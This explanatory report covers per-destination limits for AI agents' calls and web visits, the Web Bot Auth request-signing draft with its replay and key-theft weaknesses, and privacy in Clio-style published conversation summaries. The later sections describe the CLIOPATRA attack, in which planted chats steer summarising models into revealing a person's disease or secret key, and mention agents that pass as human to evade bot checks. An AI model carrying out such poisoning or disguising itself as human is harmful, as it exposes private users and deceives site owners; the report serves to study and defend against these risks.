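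Anthropic applies robots.txt to its training and search crawlers and to Claude-User, which fetches pages at users' request. But it doesn't explain whether a crawl delay would apply to all users' fetches combined or to each user's separately. If a one-second delay applied to each user separately, a site could still receive 10,000 requests a second from 10,000 users. Anthropic has separate rules for the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks.

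OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user's question prompts each visit, and the AI search company Perplexity takes the same position, according to PPC Land. This is somewhat reasonable, since people don't consult robots.txt before opening a page. The argument is weaker when the concern is server load, because a request takes the same work to serve whatever prompted it, and one question can lead an agent to open many pages.

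Google's policy on automated phone calls is the closest documented practice to a per-destination limit. Google phones businesses in much of the United States for customers who want to book an appointment, check a restaurant's waiting time or confirm a price. Google says it limits the number of calls "for the same info" and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. A business can opt out in its settings or by asking during a call.

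To limit repeated calls for the same information, Google probably has to keep a shared count of calls across many customers, but it doesn't publish the limit or explain how it counts. Google's wording also may not cover bookings, because two customers who want different appointments are not asking for the same information. A business can turn the calls on or off, but has no published way to set a maximum number.

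Meta has published less about Muse, which can make calls like those in the venue example. Users can have it phone several contractors for quotes, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Da Costa's *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses* notes that Meta had not said how many calls each plan included when it opened calling to all paying US subscribers in November 2026. Such an allowance would limit each user's calls, but there appears to be no public information about a limit on how often all Muse agents together may call one business.

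Providers may have internal limits that they keep private to make them harder to evade. But then a venue owner couldn't find out whether a limit exists, whether it is working or how to ask for a lower one. EFF recommends that anyone running a crawler let site owners request a maximum rate, and the same option would be useful for agents that send messages and make calls.

### Gaps that one provider cannot close

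Like a limit on each account's actions, a per-destination limit is easiest to enforce when the provider runs the tools itself. When an agent works on a user's own computer, the provider usually still receives the model's requests, but the computer carries out the action, often as a click at some position on the screen. The provider would have to work out the destination from a screenshot. This is easier when the provider also makes the browser. Anthropic has built a browser into an app for Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*. It could in principle have the browser check a shared counter before loading a page, though a user could avoid the check by switching to another browser. If the model also runs on the user's computer, no provider is involved.

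Even a perfect limit at one provider would not protect a venue from other providers' agents. Besides Meta, Tom's Guide lists Google, Genspark, Instinct and CALL-E as companies whose AI assistants can make phone calls. If each of the five allowed 40 enquiries a day to a venue, it could receive 200, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to answer at two minutes each. No company would exceed its limit or know the total.

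The providers could share a counter, but each would learn something about how many customers its rivals were sending to each business. They could also divide a fixed total among themselves, though they would have to agree on the shares and revise them whenever a new provider entered the market. Only the destination receives all the traffic, so it could set the total itself and give each provider a share, if it could tell whose agents were visiting.

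## Signed requests that tell a website whose agent is calling

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for signing an agent's web requests, so a website can check whose key produced the signature. A venue that can answer 40 enquiries a day could then accept, for example, eight from each of five providers. The standard would help with enquiries sent through the venue's online form, but not with those made by email or phone.

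### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

Most web requests include a user-agent string, a short text that names the program making the request, such as Chrome. Any program can send any string, so a scraper can pose as a well-known agent. Honest operators may also have a reason to send a misleading string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent built on Chromium, the software behind Chrome, whose operator wants sites to treat it as Chromium so that pages display properly. In August 2025, Willison found that the string sent by ChatGPT agent named Chrome.

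A site can also compare the request's IP address, which identifies the connection it came from, with a list that the agent's operator publishes. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but they have become less informative because many operators rent cloud servers. The address then belongs to the cloud company, and little ties it to the operator using it that day. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up, and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026) points out that many agents run on shared browser services or users' own devices, which have no stable addresses that the operator owns.

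An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That might work for a few partners, but an agent may visit any site on the internet, and changing a password that thousands of sites hold would be slow and risky.

### How a signature works

Public-key signatures avoid the need for a shared password. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Making a signature requires the private key, but anyone can check one with the public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer calculates

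4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The signer sends 4 with the signature 16, and the recipient calculates

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

The answer matches, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the 4 to a 5 in transit, the answer would not have matched. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which would take far too much computing to factor. To sign text, software first hashes it into a number.

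### From the agent's key to the website's check

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, took up their draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history. The draft's details may still change.

The operator starts by publishing its public keys in a key directory, normally a file at a fixed location on its own website. Its software then adds three headers to every request:

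- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address that leads to the keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature was made, when it expires and which key to use.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The software writes each part of the request that the signature will cover on its own line, adds the details from `Signature-Input`, and signs the resulting text. The draft requires the signature to cover `Signature-Agent` and either the domain of the site receiving the request or the full address of the page. An operator can also cover other parts, such as the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting a form, and the path, which identifies the page.

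When the request arrives, the website's software does the following:

1. It reads the three headers and checks that the signature has not expired.
2. It looks for the key in its saved copy of the operator's directory. If it has no copy, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from the domain in the address.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

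The site and the operator need no prior relationship. The site fetches the directory once and uses a saved copy for later requests until that copy expires.

Meunier and Major warn sites to look up each key together with the address that published it. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on its own domain and send a site a request that correctly gives that domain, so that the site's software saves the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but give ChatGPT's address. Software that searches its saved keys by key alone would find a match and attribute the request to ChatGPT. OpenAI could not detect or stop this, because the site's software would never check OpenAI's directory.

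The sender chooses the address, so an attacker could also make a site fetch enormous files or contact machines on its own internal network. The draft therefore recommends limiting the response size, the fetch time and the addresses a site will contact.

If the directory is unavailable, the site may not be able to tell whether a signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to record this as "unverified", separately from "invalid", because an operator's server can fail without anyone having forged a signature.

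Checking a signature takes some computing time. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site needing to respond quickly can send its response first, check the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the caller's later requests. That seems reasonable when an agent is reading a page, but risky when it is making a booking or payment that the site cannot easily undo.

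### One request in detail

Willison published the headers from a real request by ChatGPT agent. They contain the following:

| Item | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | chatgpt.com | The site to check for the public key |
| Covered parts | Domain, method, path and `Signature-Agent` | Changing any of these makes the signature invalid |
| `created` | 1754340838 | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
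| `expires` | 1754344438 | One hour later |
| `keyid` | Begins "otMqcjr1" | The key that made the signature |
| `nonce` | A long string | Lets the site notice if the same signature arrives twice |
| `alg` | ed25519 | The signature method, a newer alternative to RSA |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |

A site checking this request would look up the key on chatgpt.com. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's directory, which lists a key with the same identifier, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025. The key was therefore valid when ChatGPT agent made the request. The identifier is a hash of the key, so a site can also confirm that the two match.

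The September 2026 draft would change the format slightly by requiring a label that matches `Signature-Agent` to its signature, because one request can contain several signatures from different companies.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. A site owner needs other evidence to conclude anything more. The owner can treat a chatgpt.com signature as OpenAI's because people already know that OpenAI runs chatgpt.com. A signature from an unfamiliar domain shows only that whoever controls the domain published the key, and they may have bought the domain recently.

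The signature also doesn't show whether a request is made with good intentions. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) sums up this limitation as "identity, not intent". If Priya and a ticket tout use the same provider's agent, their requests carry equally valid signatures. A valid signature doesn't show that Priya authorised a particular booking, or that the site has agreed to accept agents.

Web Bot Auth does not identify to the site which user an agent is working for. Meunier and Major leave authenticating people out of the protocol and warn against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use the key to track that person.

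A signature does not prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, and proposes a separate check for whether a model is taking part.

A missing signature does not prove anything about who sent a request. Most web requests are unsigned, whether they come from a person, an honest agent that has not adopted the standard, or a program trying to hide.

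### Copied signatures, stolen keys and discarded names

In a replay attack, someone copies a signed request and sends it again. Encryption normally hides the signature headers from outsiders, but they can leak through a site's logs or an intermediary that handles its traffic. The parts of the request that the signature covers limit how an attacker can reuse it. A signature made for one site's domain will not work at another site. But if it covers only the domain and `Signature-Agent`, the attacker can attach it to any request to that site, including a spam form submission. The site would count all of these requests against the provider's quota.

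OpenAI's signature also covers the method and path, so an attacker could reuse it only for the same kind of request to the same page. To also protect text submitted through a form, an operator can add a hash of it to the request and include that hash in the signature. The draft does not require this, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages.

An expiry time limits how long a copied signature works. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* says that a minute is often enough. A site can also reject any nonce it has seen before, though the draft leaves that choice to the site. The software then has to check and record the nonce in a single step, as with permits for a destination.

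Some signatures have lasted much longer. Shopify, which hosts online shops, lets merchants create signatures for tools that need to visit their own shops. One that a merchant posted on Shopify's developer forum, in *The new signature header to prevent 429 doesn't work for add to cart ajax call*, was made in October 2025 and set to expire exactly 90 days later. It covered only the domain and `Signature-Agent`. In *Shopify bot detection white listing*, Webeyez asks merchants to create a signature so that its monitoring service can access their shops.

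For those 90 days, anyone with a copy of the signature could use it much like a password for that shop, though the damage from a leak would be limited to that one shop. The September 2026 draft forbids using a signature as a long-lived credential and advises against asking users to copy one into other companies' tools.

Operators should also replace their keys from time to time. An operator can avoid interruptions by publishing the new key alongside the old one, signing with the new one, and later removing the old one. The address stays the same, so sites can keep any trust or limits they have attached to it.

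The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove it from the directory, but a site with a saved copy will keep accepting the key until that copy expires. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy for a day, so a thief could use the key at some sites for up to a day after its removal. Short expiry times on signatures do not prevent this, because someone with the private key can keep making new ones.

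An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again with another. Meunier and Major say the protocol does not try to stop this, because they designed it for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Giving up chatgpt.com would hurt OpenAI much more than having to buy a new domain would hurt a spammer.

A site can make a new name less useful by giving unfamiliar signers a low limit. But if each signer were allowed 10 requests a minute, a spammer with 500 domains could still send 5,000. The site could instead make all unfamiliar signers share one limit, such as 100 requests a minute. This would contain the spammer, but honest newcomers would have to compete with it for those requests.

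### One reputation for all of a provider's users

With signatures, a site can log, limit or block requests by operator, as it does now by IP address. The venue in the party example could cap signed agents without turning away people who fill in the form themselves. It could also distinguish a flood of requests by one provider's agents from a general rise in demand, as long as the agents sign their requests.

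All the users behind one signature then share a quota. Suppose a ticket site accepts 1,000 requests a minute from one provider. The provider's 9,900 ordinary users together make 990 requests a minute, but 100 resellers make 40 each, adding another 4,000. If the site rejects the excess at random, about 80% of the ordinary users' requests fail.

Every request has the same operator's signature, so only the provider, which knows what account each request came from, can single out the resellers. If the provider limits each account to one request a minute, the resellers make 100 requests instead of 4,000, the total falls to 1,090, and about 92% get through. The provider's ordinary users then get much better service.

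A quota gives the provider a reason to pool common questions and set its own limit for each venue, even when all of its users are honest. Otherwise, its users will waste time on enquiries that the venue's website rejects.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much the provider would lose. If one venue out of 400 blocks its agents, the provider may not notice, and a shop that gets a third of its orders through those agents is unlikely to block them. Rules that cover many sites have more force. Shopify applies its limits to all the shop pages it hosts, and a change in how Cloudflare classifies an agent could affect many of its customers' sites at once. This power has also led to disputes over who should act as a gatekeeper.

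Sites can also weaken providers' incentive to police their users by treating all agents alike. When Cloudflare announced a category for signed agents in August 2025, Lee explained in *The age of agents* that large customers would soon be able to write one rule for the whole group. Such a rule is simple to manage, but it treats careful providers the same as careless ones.

The signer may also not be the company that runs the model. Cloudflare's category covers agents whose browser platform signs for its customers. If Priya's deployer gets its model from one company and a remote browser from another, such as Browserbase, a venue may see only Browserbase's signature. If the venue blocked the agent, Browserbase would suffer, but the model's provider is the one that receives the conversation and may be able to see that something is wrong. The two companies would have to share information, or the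 deployer would have to watch its own users.

The September 2026 draft helps somewhat by allowing a request to contain signatures from both the agent and the remote browser. But these signatures show only that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, not that the agent's operator authorised the browser to act. Cloudflare is also experimenting with a header that names the operator behind a request that arrives through an intermediary Cloudflare trusts.

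### Limits at Shopify

Shopify has the clearest published example of limits that depend on signatures. Its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026) announced stricter limits for bots and agents that visit its shops, effective from 30 May 2026. Unsigned requests get the strictest limits, and operators must sign to qualify for higher ones. Operators that need still higher limits can request them without first registering with Cloudflare.

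Shopify has a related scheme for agents that use its tools to search a catalogue, fill a cart and check out. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* describes three tiers based on how an agent identifies itself. Agents with stronger identification get higher limits and access to more sensitive tools. Tying access to identification makes sense because a false identity does more harm at the checkout than in the catalogue. An agent can complete a purchase if it has an access token with permission to do so.

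Operators have reported that signing does not always work as they expected. *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI but succeeds residentially* describes a crawler that got immediate 429 errors when run on Oracle's cloud, but completed all 28 of its Shopify tasks from a home connection with the same key and identity. The operator had confirmed that the signature was valid, but could not tell whether Shopify had recognised it. If Shopify did recognise it, the IP address apparently still mattered. For the merchant with the 90-day signature, the signature worked for viewing pages but not for adding an item to the cart.

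### What an agent's card can declare

A signature gives a site an address but little information about the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* that operators also publish a "card", a short file describing the agent in a standard format. The fourth revision, issued on 27 October 2026, is still an individual proposal that the working group has not adopted.

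A card can include the following information, nearly all of it optional:

| Field | What the operator declares |
|---|---|
| Contacts | How to reach the operator, usually by email |
| Trigger | Whether a user's request or an autonomous crawl prompts the visits |
| Purpose | What the operator will use the collected data for |
| robots.txt compliance | Whether the agent follows robots.txt |
| Rate expectation | How many requests to expect, such as an average of 10 a second and a maximum of 100 |
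| Rate control | How a site can slow the agent down, such as by returning 429 errors |
| Known URLs | Pages the agent is likely to visit |

The contacts field could help a venue owner who wants fewer enquiries but does not know whom to ask. A site could also use the declared rate to spot unusual traffic. If an agent that normally makes 10 requests a second suddenly makes 1,000, the operator may have a fault or a stolen key, and the site can use the contacts on the card to report it.

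Registries would make cards easier to find. In this proposal, a registry is just a list of addresses, which anyone could publish and a site could download. The publisher could make it public or restrict it to authorised users.

Guerreiro and colleagues have not settled on a format for either rate field, and they do not specify whether the expected rate applies to each site or to all of the agent's traffic. Ten requests a second is very little across the entire web, but a single venue's site would receive 864,000 requests a day at that rate. A fixed rate also suits a crawler, whose operator plans its visits, better than an agent, whose traffic depends on what users want.

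The request rate declared on a card does not restrict the agent, so a site that wants no more than ten requests a second still has to count requests and refuse the excess. Under the draft, sites should not treat anything on a card as verified behaviour, because the operator writes it. Guerreiro and colleagues also set robots.txt compliance to "false" unless an operator declares otherwise, so that sites do not assume good behaviour from a blank field.

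### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI and Google both document agents that sign their requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser OpenAI hosts for ChatGPT Work signs its requests using the chatgpt.com address. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists that agent's key directory and labels its access "intermediary" because end users can control it.

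Google (2026) introduced the name Google-Agent in March for agents that run on its own infrastructure, and published instructions for checking their signatures in May. It calls the work experimental and signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, without saying what share. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings.

Several companies that host browsers for other people's agents also sign their requests. Lee listed ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Block's Goose as the first agents in Cloudflare's new category, and Cloudflare's own hosted browser was already signing its requests. According to tianpan.co, Amazon added signatures to its AgentCore browser so that agents could skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to block bots.

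Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects, once an operator has registered its keys. Search Engine Journal names Akamai as another network that supports the standard. A small site that already uses one of these services can therefore benefit without writing any software.

The companies do not all use the same version of the draft. The September 2026 draft requires the new labelled form of the `Signature-Agent` header, and Google's agents use that form, according to its instructions. According to Cloudflare's documentation, messages in that form will fail its check. If both pages are current and complete, Cloudflare could not verify Google's signatures in the standard way, and an operator would have to break the draft's rules to pass Cloudflare's check. This mismatch is probably temporary while the standard is changing, but in the meantime it could make an honest agent look unverified.

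*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of disclosure, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only one, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that a site could check. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or anyone else, that they are AI.

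Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their developers haven't documented. The survey also predates Google's experiment, and its 30 agents did not include Goose, Browserbase or Anchor Browser. More agents sign their requests now, but nobody appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature.

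Requests are harder to sign when the agent runs on the user's computer. If the provider put its private key in the app, users could extract it and sign whatever they liked. If each copy of the app had its own key, sites could use the key to recognise the user. The provider could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then learn the address of every page the user's agent visited.

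Some operators may also prefer not to sign, because sites often treat people better than bots and an unsigned agent can sometimes pass for a person. Staufer and colleagues report that the company Browser Use advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human", and that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Shopify's stricter limits for unsigned bots give operators a reason to sign, but they work only when Shopify can recognise a bot without a signature. Cloudflare's system missed most of the agents in the *FP-Agent* tests, so a site that limits signed agents too tightly may encourage their operators to stop signing.

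## What published summaries can reveal about individuals

Providers publish some of their cluster descriptions, so a private conversation can affect text that anyone can read. None of Clio's privacy filters comes with a proof that it works, and researchers disagree about whether several imperfect filters together are enough.

The argument for layered filters assumes that they fail independently. If each of four filters independently missed one private detail in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. The calculation doesn't hold if someone can write a conversation that defeats several filters at once.

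### Leaks that nobody planned

In *CanaryBench*, Adobe researcher Mehta (2026) tested how private text can leak when nobody is trying to extract it. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries" in about 60% of them: invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases that would be easy to spot in a summary. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

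Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (about 3%) appeared, because each description quoted only a few conversations. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and masked any text that looked like an identifier. This stopped every leak but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

Quotations unsurprisingly leak what they quote, and Clio's descriptions are not meant to quote anyone. The test was also easy for the defence, because the masking software had patterns for the canaries. It would have missed a description such as "the only vet in a certain village", which contains no name or number. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *RAT-Bench* about tools that remove personal details from text. Developers have usually tested whether these tools remove particular identifiers,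 which doesn't show whether a reader could still identify the person.

### Leaks that an attacker causes

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who adds conversations to the data to find out which disease a particular person has. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend. The attacker also knows how the system works, has a list of possible diseases, can open some accounts and can read the published summaries.

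The attacker plants chats that resemble the one the person probably wrote, so that the clustering algorithm groups them together. The planted chats also steer the models that write the summaries towards including the person's private details. The cluster looks large enough to publish, but all of it except one real person's conversation is the attacker's own text.

The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real chats from WildChat, the public collection, along with the planted chats and one synthetic medical chat. They repeated this for 100 medical chats, which a model had written from artificial patient records. They also ran the copy with four families of models. When the attacker named a disease only if the summaries revealed one, the results were as follows:

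| Models running the copy | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure, extraction in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision, therefore comes from Qwen, a family of models that Clio's prompts were not designed for. The Claude figure is lower but more relevant to Anthropic. An attacker who gets a correct answer for 17 people in 100, and knows which 17, has still learned a great deal. Guesses based only on age, gender and symptom identified the disease 22% of the time, but the guesser didn't know which ones were correct.

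The attack became less effective as the dataset grew, because the planted chats landed in the target's cluster less often. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents only two people out of 100, so it is imprecise. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few definite disclosures are a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect everyone in the data.

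The filters failed at more than one stage. Before the attack began, Claude's summaries of individual medical chats already mentioned the disease 49% of the time. In a separate test of the final audit, on 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted a disease, the auditor flagged none and gave more than half of them its best privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the clusters contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common information. Those reasons would be sensible for a description of hundreds of patients, but each of these clusters described a single patient.

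The attack also worked on other kinds of secrets. In a test on 100 programming chats, it recovered the user's secret access key from 56. These chats were unusually easy targets because each contained an instruction for the model to reproduce the key exactly.

Anthropic's own threat model, which sets out the harms the company tries to prevent, includes inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition. It therefore covers disease, even though the examples of private information in Clio's prompts are names, locations and contact details, which could suggest that the prompts weren't meant to remove diseases. The two sides agree that such an inference would violate privacy but disagree about whether anyone could make it in practice.

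The experiment also made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The target's chat was always in the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to guess that the person had discussed the illness with Claude during the right weeks. A real dataset might also contain several people of the same age and gender with the same symptom, so the attacker could learn a stranger's disease and attribute it to the target.

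### Anthropic's audit and its critics

In August 2026 Anthropic published the cluster descriptions from the studies that Stanford, Oxford and METR had run through Clio. The data came from individual users' accounts in April and May and excluded business and API customers. Anthropic staff read every description before sharing it with the researchers.

Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users or find another violation of the threat model. Anthropic reports that they had $1,000 of Claude credits and could get more if needed. They did not reidentify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive of that tool.

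Anthropic did not count this as a violation, because the link did not reveal which person or organisation had used the tool. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases with the Imperial team's linking method.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled reader would struggle to identify people from these descriptions. But the Imperial team received finished clusters, so it could not plant conversations beforehand and did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. Publishing full transcripts is much riskier than publishing these descriptions. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents could reidentify participants in interviews whose transcripts Anthropic had released in full.

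Anthropic instead argues that planting chats is impractical. An outsider would not know what question the researchers were asking, or when to plant the chats, because Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only after a study. The planted chats would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic accepts that this is possible but considers the effort far out of proportion to the reward. It also considers a malicious researcher a small risk, because its staff review each study's design and run it on WildChat first.

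Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic assessed these two risks separately, but a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could both know the study's questions and plant chats to exploit them. The main remaining obstacle would be the number of chats required, which could run to millions. Anthropic's reports describe malicious actors who generate traffic on that scale, as in the campaign it attributed to Alibaba. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

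### What random sampling does to the odds

An attacker can make up for random sampling by planting more chats, but cannot make the target's own chat more likely to be sampled. Suppose Anthropic draws 250,000 conversations, about as many as for each outside study, at random from 100 million. Each one, including the target's, has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. If the attacker plants 30,000 chats, about 75 should be sampled, enough to exceed a minimum cluster size of 50.

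Clio's summarising model also reads just 50 summaries from each cluster. If the cluster contains 75 planted chats and the target's, the target's summary has a 50 in 76 chance, or 66%, of being among them. If the attack then works 2% of the time, as it did with Claude models and 100,000 chats, the overall chance is

1/400 × 0.66 × 0.02 ≈ 1 in 30,000

The odds change if a study covers a narrower subject. Clio can select conversations by topic before sampling, so suppose a study of health questions draws its 250,000 conversations from only 1 million:

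| | Broad study | Narrow study |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations to sample from | 100 million | 1 million |
| Chance that the target's chat is in the sample | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4 |
| Planted chats needed to get about 75 into the sample | 30,000 | 300 |
| Rough chance of learning the target's disease | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 300 |

These pool sizes are invented, and the last row depends on a success rate measured from two people, but the difference between the columns is large. An attacker who targeted enough people to expect one success would need to plant about 900 million chats in the broad study, but only about 90,000 in the narrow one. The second figure assumes that attacks on different people don't interfere with each other, which the researchers have not tested.

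Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing for broad studies but weaker for narrow ones on sensitive subjects, especially if someone involved knows the question in advance. A higher minimum cluster size would help, because the attacker would have to plant more chats and the target's chats would make up a smaller share of the cluster.

Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, takes a position between the two sides. In a passage reproduced in jmason.ie's *Research highlight* (2026), he recalls finding Clio's layered design relatively reasonable, though he was mildly surprised that Anthropic had not used a method with provable guarantees. He thinks Clio may not need one in practice, but that providers should explain why they believe they can do without it. One of his reasons, written by March 2026, was that Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. The August release has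 since weakened that reason.

### A limit that does not depend on the attacker

Exact counts can reveal a person even when the provider hides small groups. Anthropic's threat model gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. A reader can subtract to find that exactly one user was highly frustrated. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results, which limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever else they know and however many chats they plant.

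To define the guarantee, take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into published results. M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget, controls how much difference one conversation can make. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit, and it can be zero.

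Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations if Priya's is included and 99 if it isn't. The provider adds a random whole number to the count, with each step further from zero less likely by a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.72, and the published count is exactly right 46% of the time and within three of the true count 97% of the time.

If the provider publishes 103, the noise was +3 if Priya's conversation was in the cluster and +4 if it wasn't. Noise of +3 is 2.72 times as likely as +4, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the cluster could now be at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.04, the factor would be about 1.04, and they could be at most 51% sure.

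### How Urania writes a summary from noisy counts

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way to extend differential privacy to written descriptions, by making sure that the model writing the published text never sees a conversation. Their system, developed at Google, works as follows:

1. **Prepare a list of keywords.** The list has about 200 entries and comes either from public data or from the private conversations through a differentially private selection.
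2. **Find cluster centres.** The system summarises and embeds each conversation as Clio does. A private version of k-means then adds noise so that no single conversation can move the centres much. Each conversation joins the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. **Estimate cluster sizes.** The system adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
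4. **Count keywords.** For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from the list. The system counts how often each keyword appears, adds noise to the counts and keeps the highest.
5. **Write the summary.** A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

For a cluster of sessions like Priya's, the model might receive the words "venue", "party", "booking" and "budget". It would have no information about Asha's seventieth birthday, so it could not mention it. If someone planted a chat with instructions for an earlier model to reveal everything about a target, that model could still only pick keywords from the list, and the noise would obscure the target's contribution to the counts.

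Each step that uses the conversations spends part of the budget, and the parts add up:

ε total = ε for centres + ε for sizes + ε for keyword counts

The privacy loss from the keyword counts doesn't depend on the number of clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one. Writing the summaries adds no privacy loss, because further calculation on results that are already private can't make them less private. Building a keyword list from private conversations does add privacy loss, which was 1 in the main tests.

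### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its output with that of a simplified, non-private version of Clio. They measured how many of the non-private version's topics Urania also found:

| Setting | ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | ε for sizes and keyword list | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 72% |
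| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting gives only a loose guarantee, because one conversation could make a particular result up to about 148 (e⁵) times as likely.

Models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately. The examples also show how much detail Urania can lose. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system's title was about Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

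*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness more directly by giving an AI agent only a system's published output and asking it detailed questions about the original conversations, such as how common something was or how two attributes were related. Using Urania's output from WildChat, the agent answered only 6% to 7% of the questions correctly, even when the researchers raised ε from 1 to 10.

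Their own system, SHIP, scored between 53% and 63% on the same questions with the same budgets. It sorts conversations into detailed categories and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. The comparison favours SHIP, which receives the analysts' questions in advance, while Urania is meant for exploring data without knowing what to look for. The results still suggest that a better design can recover much of what noise seems to destroy. But SHIP had trouble with conversations that moved through many topics, because few people follow the same long sequence. Agents' chains of tool calls could pose the same problem.

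The evidence that Urania protects people better in practice is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell from the summaries that a sensitive medical conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system, so neither system leaked much to someone who only read the output.

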